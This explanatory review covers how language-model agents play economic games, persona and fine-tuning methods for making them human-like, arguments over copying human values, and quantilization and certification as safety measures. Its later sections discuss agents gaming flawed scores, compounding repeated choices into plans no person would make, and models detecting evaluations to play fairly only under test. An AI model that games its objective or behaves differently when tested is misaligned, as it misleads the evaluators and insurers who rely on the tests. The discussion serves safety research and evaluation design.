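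Almost every GPT-4 agent given simple instructions offered 50 coins. Some of those given examples offered 40 instead, and 40 was usually the most common offer when reasons were added. Responders given examples almost always accepted offers above 20 and refused offers of 10 or less. Kitadai and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning moves agents away from human play and towards the theoretical solution, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts.

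The change is small, since an offer of 40 is still far from zero and responders still refused money. Forty percent is the average human offer in Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection, so in that respect the change brought the agents closer to people. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with simple instructions moved offers towards an even split, which isn't the theoretical solution. The set-ups differed in more than reasoning, because the examples were real human choices and the researchers wrote the reasons.

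Models from 2025 don't follow a simple trend. In Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games, DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% and GPT-5.1 offered 45%, though both can reason at length. Such differences suggest that training affects how a model uses its reasoning, and that better reasoning doesn't by itself make a model play selfishly.

#### The bounded-rationality hypothesis

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* uses Kitadai and colleagues' result to support its theory that language models lack δ, the correction that people add to the theoretical baseline. It proposes that this is because people rely on shortcuts when they can't do all the calculations the baseline requires, whereas a model has read the solutions to famous games and can reproduce them. In a game that nobody has written about, a model should make different errors from people.

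The theory is still a hypothesis, because nobody has yet tested its predictions. If it is right, human departures from the baseline should vary with features of the game, go in a predictable direction, depend on earlier rounds and persist when the wording changes. They should also be larger against a named opponent than against an anonymous group, by at least half a standard deviation.

Some existing results count against the hypothesis. In one study that the paper itself summarizes, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, so the model was further than people from the baseline of no cooperation. GPT-4's refusal to forgive shows that a model's play can depend strongly on earlier rounds. The hypothesis is also that the missing correction comes from training on text prediction, but Shapira and colleagues' base models, which had only that training,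 were further from equilibrium than the post-trained ones.

### Personas built from behavioural data

If training leaves a model unlike people, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Gao, Burtch and colleagues found that many prompts fail in the 11–20 game, but a detailed description of real people's behaviour may work better. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* tests this with data on 1,000 people in the United States. Earlier researchers had measured 21 traits in each person, including altruism, trust, patience, overconfidence and dislike of unequal outcomes.

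Each of 1,000 agents received one person's measurements, along with age and gender, and played the ultimatum game. A second version used only six of the traits, chosen to represent the rest. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the agents' choices and those of students on MobLab, in hundredths, so lower is closer:

| Model and role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
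| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With the better of the two personas, the distance fell by 58% to 69% for responders but only by 14% to 33% for proposers. Responders without personas accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, but with personas their acceptance rate rose gradually with the offer, as it does for people. The researchers think proposers are harder to simulate because a proposer has to anticipate what someone else will do, and a list of fixed traits may not help much with that.

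Gemini's responders behaved more like people when given six traits than when given 21, possibly because the model took the longer list too literally and refused too many offers. A researcher using this method with a new model would have to test both versions against human data first, which reduces the savings from using simulated people.

The traits also come from experiments on altruism, trust and fairness, which are closely related to the ultimatum game. Telling an agent how much the person it represents dislikes having less than others comes close to telling it which offers to refuse. This is a legitimate way to carry information from one game to another, but the researchers didn't test it in any other game. The traits also came from different people than those who played the game, so the results can show whether the agents' choices are distributed like people's choices, but not whether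 each agent chooses as its own person would.

### Training on human choices

A more demanding remedy is to train the model further on choices people have made, so that it learns to match those choices rather than to win people's approval. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025 to predict human behaviour in many different tasks. In the 11–20 game, Centaur's answers diverged from people's about half as much as those of the closest ordinary model with the standard prompt, which is some evidence that this training carries over to new tasks. GPT-4o matched people much more closely than Centaur did, but only after it was trained on people's answers to that same game.

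According to a passage quoted in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses from past social-science experiments, and its answers matched human distributions 36% better than a base model's and 15% better than GPT-4o's. These are averages over many kinds of question, so they don't show how well the model would do in a new economic game.

Shapira and colleagues' findings raise the question of whether to start from a base model or a post-trained one when training on human data. If post-training suppresses choices that people often make, further training has to restore them, so starting from the base model might require less data. This would be easy to test by training both versions of an open model on the same data.

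### Adjusting risk preferences

Developers can also train a model towards a single trait. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) worked on attitudes to risk in two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They first asked both models how 400 personas, written by another model, would feel about risk. Llama classified 44% of the male personas and 4% of the female personas as risk-loving, exaggerating a difference that researchers have found in people.

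When the same models had to choose between gambles and sure sums, the personas hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues measured this by fitting the value function of prospect theory, a standard account of how people judge gains and losses:

*v*(*x*) = *xᵃ* for a gain of *x*, and −λ(−*x*)ᵇ for a loss.

If *a* and *b* are equal, a λ above 1 means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, as it usually does for people. Llama's λ was about 0.5 for both male and female personas, so losses weighed less in their choices than they usually do in people's.

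Liu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of statements. For a persona it had classified as risk-seeking, a model learned to prefer a statement such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" to a cautious one. They tested the trained models on new personas and on gambles, which the training had not included.

Llama's figures from before training imply that personas that seek risk in both gains and losses gave a $100 loss 31% as much weight as a $100 gain. For personas that avoid risk in both, the figure was 28%, but it should have been higher than for the risk-seeking ones. After training, the figures were 18% for the risk-seeking personas and 37% for the cautious ones, which is the right order. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't change.

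After training, even the cautious personas gave a loss little more than a third of the weight of an equal gain, while people usually give losses more weight. The training improved the differences between personas but did not bring their overall weighting of losses to a human level. It used no human choices, because the labels came from the models' own classifications and another model wrote the personas. The test therefore shows that a model became more consistent with its personas, but showing that it became more like people would require a comparison with real people's gambles.

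### Training on a chosen utility function

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* rejects human choices as the standard. The researchers argue that ordinary models cooperate too much and respond too little to incentives. They chose two utility functions, calculated the best strategies under each, and trained copies of GPT-4o on a small set of these strategies and the reasoning behind them.

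One copy maximises only its own payoff. The second also takes into account what would happen if everyone acted as it does, giving a weight of *k* to the payoff it would get if the other player made the same choice and 1 − *k* to the payoff it actually gets. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 dollars for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone, the second copy values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*. It therefore cooperates with a cooperator when *k* is above 1/2, while the selfish copy always defects.

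After training, both copies followed their utility functions more consistently than the original GPT-4o did in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. The researchers also tested them on two tasks outside the training games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both copies favoured saving the larger number of lives. The selfish copy was less willing to buy such a car if its own family might be sacrificed, while the moral copy gave the same answer whoever was in the car.

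The other task was a market with two competing sellers. When the prompt hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to what a monopolist would charge. The selfish copy charged less and the moral copy less still, but both stayed above the competitive equilibrium price. When the prompt stressed competition, the original charged slightly more than the equilibrium price, the selfish copy matched it, and the moral copy charged well below it.

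The training clearly carried over to new tasks, but these agents are judged on whether they act on the preferences someone picked for them, whereas Centaur is judged on how well it predicts people's choices, including their mistakes. A company that used the selfish copy to set prices would get consistent decisions, and the copy's success wouldn't depend on whether human sellers would have charged the same.

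## Whether an agent should choose as people do

How closely an agent should match people, and which people, depends on its role. An economist who uses a pricing agent to simulate a market needs it to charge what human sellers would, but a company that uses it to set prices does not.

### Four roles

An agent that stands in for human subjects should match the population it represents, including its faults. Suppose a government tests a voluntary savings scheme on simulated workers who are more patient than real ones. The scheme could appear to work in the simulation but leave real workers with too little for retirement. The spread of choices matters as well as the average. Rules against free riding exist because of a selfish minority, and they look unnecessary in a simulation that lacks one. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively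 than humans* (2024), an interview about the behavioural Turing test, Mei warned that ChatGPT's preferences were much narrower than the human range, which limited its use for product design, policymaking and education. The warning concerned models from 2023.

An agent that spends someone else's money should follow that person's considered wishes. Suppose a woman lets an agent pay her bills and decide how much to give to charity. She wants to give 5% of her income, and would say so if the agent asked. An agent that matches the population gives what other people give, while one that matches her own recent choices gives nothing, because her standing order expired two years ago and she never noticed. Her past choices are useful evidence of her wishes, but they include her oversights. An agent that departs from her wishes misspends her money, and if it chooses as people do, she may not notice,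 because every payment looks like one that somebody might have chosen.

Models can also carry their own generosity into work they do for others. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu estimate the preferences of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from its play in three kinds of game. Its dislike of having more than the other player (the beta in Fehr and Schmidt's formula) was 0.67, against 0.24 for people. By that formula, a dictator with a beta of 0.67 gives away half the money, and one with a beta of 0.24 keeps it all. The human figure describes an average participant, and many real dictators do give. But if GPT-4o treated its principal's money as its own, it would give half of it to a stranger.

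An agent that bargains with people on someone else's behalf, such as a shop's agent haggling with customers, has no reason to match anyone's choices for their own sake. But customers plan around how people usually behave, and an agent that behaves differently can cost them money. In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, and the partner finished with 10 points instead of 82. A partner who had known this in advance would have played differently, so telling customers how an agent plays could prevent much of the harm, even if it still doesn't play as they do. Even an agent that chose as people do might not be treated like a person, because people in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment became less fair and cooperative when ChatGPT made the decisions.

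Mei suggests that ChatGPT's altruism and cooperativeness may suit it to negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. In a negotiation, though, an agent's altruism toward the other side hurts the person it represents. If the agent acts for a tenant, each concession to the landlord raises her rent. The suggestion makes more sense for a mediator, who represents neither side.

An adviser needs to predict how people choose, but needn't choose as they do. GPT-4 always offered half in the 100-dollar ultimatum game on MobLab, and so earned about 12 dollars more than people did. A client who wants to earn as much as possible would therefore lose about that much if her adviser recommended typical human offers. An adviser that knows how often people refuse low offers would do better. The adviser's recommendations should match the client's considered aims, and its estimates should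 match the facts, whatever most people believe. Her own dislike of losing money is a reason to recommend a safe investment, but the popularity of the safest option isn't. Bad advice does less immediate damage than a bad purchase because the client can ignore it, but people often ask for advice when they can't judge the answer themselves.

### From what people do to what ought to be done

In three of these roles, the agent needs an aim that human choices don't supply directly. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an agent can't learn the right aim just by copying people. They call value alignment "mimetic" if a system imitates what people do, prefer or say, and "anchored" if it ties the system's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or health. A mimetic agent is as honest as the average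 person, while an anchored agent is always honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman about where his victim is.

Their argument has these steps:

1. Copying gives an agent facts about what people do, prefer or say.
2. Value alignment requires conclusions about what the agent ought to do.
3. No valid argument leads from facts alone to a conclusion about what ought to be done.
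4. So facts about people can support such a conclusion only together with a moral premise.
5. The obvious premise, that machines ought to have our values, is unacceptable, because people behave badly and don't want all the values they see in one another.
6. Copying therefore can't secure value alignment by itself. Someone has to justify a moral principle on other grounds.

Kim and colleagues call the mistake of drawing an "ought" from facts alone the naturalistic fallacy, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903. For example, if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. Philosophers disagree about how far the rule against such inferences extends, partly because of odd cases. If few people tell the truth, it validly follows that either some people don't tell the truth or lying is ethical. But the fact supports only the first part of that conclusion, so it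 gives us no reason to think that lying is ethical.

There are obvious reasons not to give machines whatever values people display. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that most people cheat a little. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and when users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it sent similar ones back until Microsoft shut it down. Putting moral questions to a vote doesn't avoid the problem, because a vote also reflects the values people hold. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38, for example, voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote.

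When an agent behaves well by copying people, it may be because someone chose which people it copied. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. It might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street, so the choice of pedestrians was partly a moral one. The paper makes a similar point about the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. If the website's designers leave race out of the scenarios, they are also making an ethical choice. The answers then misrepresent a prejudiced culture, and nobody has examined whether that culture's other preferences are ethical.

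The argument is more about whether copying people is justified than about how the agent will behave. An agent that copies honest people will be honest, even though the copying doesn't show that honesty is right. The objections to giving machines "our values" apply only if "our values" means whatever people happen to do. They don't refute the claim that machines ought to act on the values people would endorse after careful thought. Those values can differ from people's behaviour, since someone who cheats may well wish that nobody did. But that claim is itself a moral premise, so Kim and colleagues are right that copying needs one.

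#### Conduct as evidence

One reply is that facts about people can still be good evidence of what matters. People often can't explain what they value, but their choices reveal some of it. Kim and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They write that if people generally prefer something, it probably makes them better off, although the inference is "hardly foolproof".

In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross thought the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people were the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. Anderson and Anderson later built a program that learned principles from the judgements of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that experts disagree, that irrelevant details sway moral intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions differ little from anyone else's.

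Scientists use theories to decide which observations are unreliable and should be discarded. To do the same with people's conduct, we need a moral view. In the dictator game, for example, many people give half and some give nothing. We can treat the even splits as evidence about fairness and the gifts of nothing as evidence about greed only if we already have some idea of what is fair. Conduct can't provide the whole of a moral view, but it can correct and refine one, for example by showing that people consistently make an exception we hadn't thought of.

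#### Practice as authority

Another reply is that what people do can sometimes change what is right, which Kim and colleagues' own theory allows. One of their principles requires a person acting for certain reasons to be able to believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he couldn't get away with it, so stealing for those reasons violates the principle.

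Suppose a driver pulls into traffic without waiting for a gap, because local drivers accept this and make room. Everyone there already acts on the same reason and traffic still flows, so the manoeuvre is acceptable. It would be wrong in a place where drivers don't expect it. An agent that drove in both places would have to learn each place's practice by observation.

Kim and colleagues treat the practice only as a fact to which a moral principle applies. We could give it more authority when reasonable values conflict. Some people think business partners should share profits equally, others that each partner's share should match what they contributed. If the partners have long shared equally and planned around it, an agent that divided profits by contribution would impose one side's values on the other. Following the practice is fairer, even though neither side has shown that its view is right.

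This reply is strongest when the people affected by a practice accept it and could have changed it. Slavery was also a shared practice, but its victims had no such choice. To decide which practices deserve respect, we therefore have to ask who had a say in them, which is a moral question we can't settle by appealing to the practice itself.

### Staying close to people for safety

Human conduct may be a useful limit on an agent's choices even if it is a poor moral standard. People know roughly what to expect from one another, and audits, credit limits and courts deal with the ways people usually go wrong. An agent that stays within the range of human behaviour is therefore easier to predict and supervise.

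Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a method called quantilization in 2015. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Suppose a quantilizer is buying office supplies. It lists 100 purchases that a human buyer would be equally likely to make, ranks them by how much they save, and picks one at random from the best ten. A maximiser would look for the cheapest option, which might be to order on credit and never pay. A quantilizer would rarely do this because human buyers rarely do.

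#### The bound on cost

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person takes action *a*, and let *q* be the fraction of human-like actions the agent chooses from, taking those with the highest scores. Within that fraction, the quantilizer takes each action with probability *D*(*a*)/*q*, and it never takes the rest. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is for a person, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows. If *c*(*a*) is a cost that the agent's score leaves out, and *c*(*a*) is never negative, then

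quantilizer's expected cost ≤ sum of *c*(*a*) × *D*(*a*)/*q* = (human expected cost)/*q*.

If people's choices have an expected harm of 0.01 and *q* is 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most 0.1. When *q* is 1, the agent imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it takes the best-scoring action that a person might take, and the bound becomes useless. Taylor also proved that no other strategy guarantees a better score under the same limit on how much more likely the agent can be than people to take any given action.

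The bound fails if harm can be negative, meaning that actions may also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden harm of 5 and the other half a hidden benefit of 5. The average human harm is 0, so the formula would put the quantilizer's harm at 0 too. But if all the top-scoring actions are harmful, its harm is 5. If the hidden benefits have a known maximum, a looser bound still holds. But Carey shows that if hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

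#### An inaccurate picture of people

The agent also has to know how people behave, and in practice it relies on an estimate. Even if the total variation distance between the estimate and how people really behave is only 0.01, an excellent match by the standards of the economic games, the estimate could give a probability of 1% to an action that nobody ever takes. If that action scores well, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 takes it 10% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves for a related method that an agent can stay close to an approximate model of people and still act unlike them.

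The cost of harmful acts is hardest to estimate when the acts are rare. Suppose bookkeepers knowingly pay a fake invoice once in 10,000 payments, at a loss of 100 dollars each time. The average cost is one cent per payment. About 90% of samples of 1,000 payments will contain no such case, and someone who relied on one of those samples would put both the human cost and the bound at zero.

The actual limit on the average cost is ten cents, and the quantilizer could well reach it. Fraud is profitable, so fraudulent payments are likely to be in the top tenth if the score counts only money gained. One in every 1,000 of the quantilizer's payments would then be fraudulent. Because the limit is only on the average, the same limit applies to a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 dollars, which also has an expected cost of one cent.

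#### Many copies and repeated choices

A risk that is tolerable in one person may not be tolerable in an agent that works for millions. A bookkeeper who makes 10,000 payments a year pays about one fake invoice. An agent that makes 100 million payments a year could pay up to 100,000 fake invoices and lose 10 million dollars while staying within the bound. Copies of one agent also share the same weaknesses, unlike bookkeepers, so a fraudster who finds an invoice that fools one copy can send it to all of them. If the losses bankrupt the company, the harm is worse than the sum of the individual losses, and a bound on each payment doesn't account for it.

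MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top tenth in each of ten rounds, a particular sequence of ten moves can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is for people. The agent can therefore carry out a plan that no person would, even though each step is ordinary. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the harms at different times are independent, which excludes plans of this kind.

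#### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, giving the agents a flawed score in each. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, when its real task was to hop forward without falling. Agents that maximised the flawed scores did badly at the real tasks, and quantilizers did better in all three games. But only one quantilizer, with *q* at 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only case the guarantee covered.

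Most of the protection therefore came from imitating people at all. The data for two of the games also hardly represent people in general, since the experimenter alone provided the demonstrations for one, and he and a student volunteer provided them for the other.

*When to use quantilization* argues that quantilization suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and where the instructions cover any serious mistakes that people often make. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

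### What people do and what they approve of

A developer could also match an agent to conduct that people approve of, as post-training already tends to do. But people may approve of different conduct from a machine than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou studied this in two experiments with a total of 2,658 people. In one, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated dictator-game splits on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers coded as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Participants could earn a bonus for picking the most common rating, a method that Krupka and Weber developed in 2013.

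Participants rated a model's choice significantly lower than a person's for 8 of the 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving £7. The largest gap, for a gift of £4, was 0.21, about a third of the distance between neighbouring ratings. The equal split was the highest-rated choice for both, but it was rated 0.20 lower when a model chose it. An equal split is hard to call unfair, so participants may have objected partly to leaving the decision to a machine. By contrast, nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to a gift of all £10 when it came from a model rather than a person.

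In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They rated refusal about equally appropriate whether a person refused or a model refused on someone's behalf. They rated refusing a model's offer as more appropriate than refusing the same offer from a person, but only when the offer was more than half of the total. For low offers, the difference was not significant.

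Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people do not want a machine delegate to be ungenerous when it decides alone, or too generous at its principal's expense. The second conclusion is less secure. If a model offers 8 out of 10 and the responder refuses, the principal loses the remaining 2, so refusing does not protect the principal. Participants may instead have seen such an offer as a malfunction from which nobody should profit.

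People also behave differently when they face a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou describe a study by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to refuse high ones. Dvorak and colleagues also found that people demanded more before accepting a language model's offer. In 2003, by contrast, Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers. Niszczota and Antoniou note that they themselves asked about norms in a single game, whereas Borthakur and colleagues observed behaviour in a repeated one. People may also resent a low offer more from a modern model than from an earlier computer because they see the model as acting for someone.

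These experiments asked people who observe or face a machine, but people who delegate to one may want something else. Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives, but didn't want to own one. Niszczota and Antoniou expect the reverse with language models, which people may overuse even though they know this is bad for society. A developer who wants people to approve of an agent therefore has to decide whether to ask them as bystanders or as customers.

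### Certifying agents with economic games

Chen and colleagues propose testing agents in economic games before companies deploy them, much as regulators stress-test banks. An accredited evaluator would vary the payoffs, roles and wording, and estimate the agent's preferences from its choices. The evaluator would then test the agent in simulated markets and institutions and report whether it met a recognised standard. The evaluator would need controlled access to the model, but the developer wouldn't have to publish its code or training data.

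Each certificate would cover a particular version of the model with specified instructions, tools, purpose and powers. If any of these changed, the certificate would lapse or require new tests. This precaution is sensible because, in Polachek and colleagues' study, repeating one request in the prompt moved some models' ultimatum offers by more than 20 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues suggest a safe harbour to encourage developers to take part in certification. If a certified agent later caused harm, courts would presume that its developer had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. The developer would also have to document its tests and disclose information about what it rewarded in post-training. A stricter system would require insurance for high-impact agents, which would give insurers a reason to demand certificates.

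A company might try to cheat by training its model to recognise famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues would have evaluators draw from a very large pool of payoffs, descriptions and settings, and look for models that play equally fairly whatever the payoffs. They would also have regulators treat software that detects a test like devices that cheat on car emissions tests. Randomly chosen payoffs make it harder to memorise answers, but a capable model may still be able to tell that it is playing a game rather than handling real money.

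Chen and colleagues use human choices as a benchmark, but an AI safety board could set different standards for different uses. It might compare pricing agents' prices with competitive prices and test whether agents that allocate benefits treat everyone alike. Chen and colleagues suggest the trust game for agents that manage other people's money, but a human standard would be wrong there. Trustees in Johnson and Mislin's collection returned 37% of what they had available, which is reasonable because the rules let them keep it all. An agent that returned 37% of a client's savings would match those trustees, but it would be keeping money that belongs to the client.

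The evidence that play in games predicts other behaviour comes mainly from an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, on which all three researchers worked. Training one copy on a moral utility function raised its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a discrimination test from 0.72 to 0.97. It didn't improve on a test of how often models make things up. These results show that training on games can affect behaviour elsewhere. They don't show whether an agent that does better in the games causes fewer losses when it handles customers' money, which an insurer would need to know.
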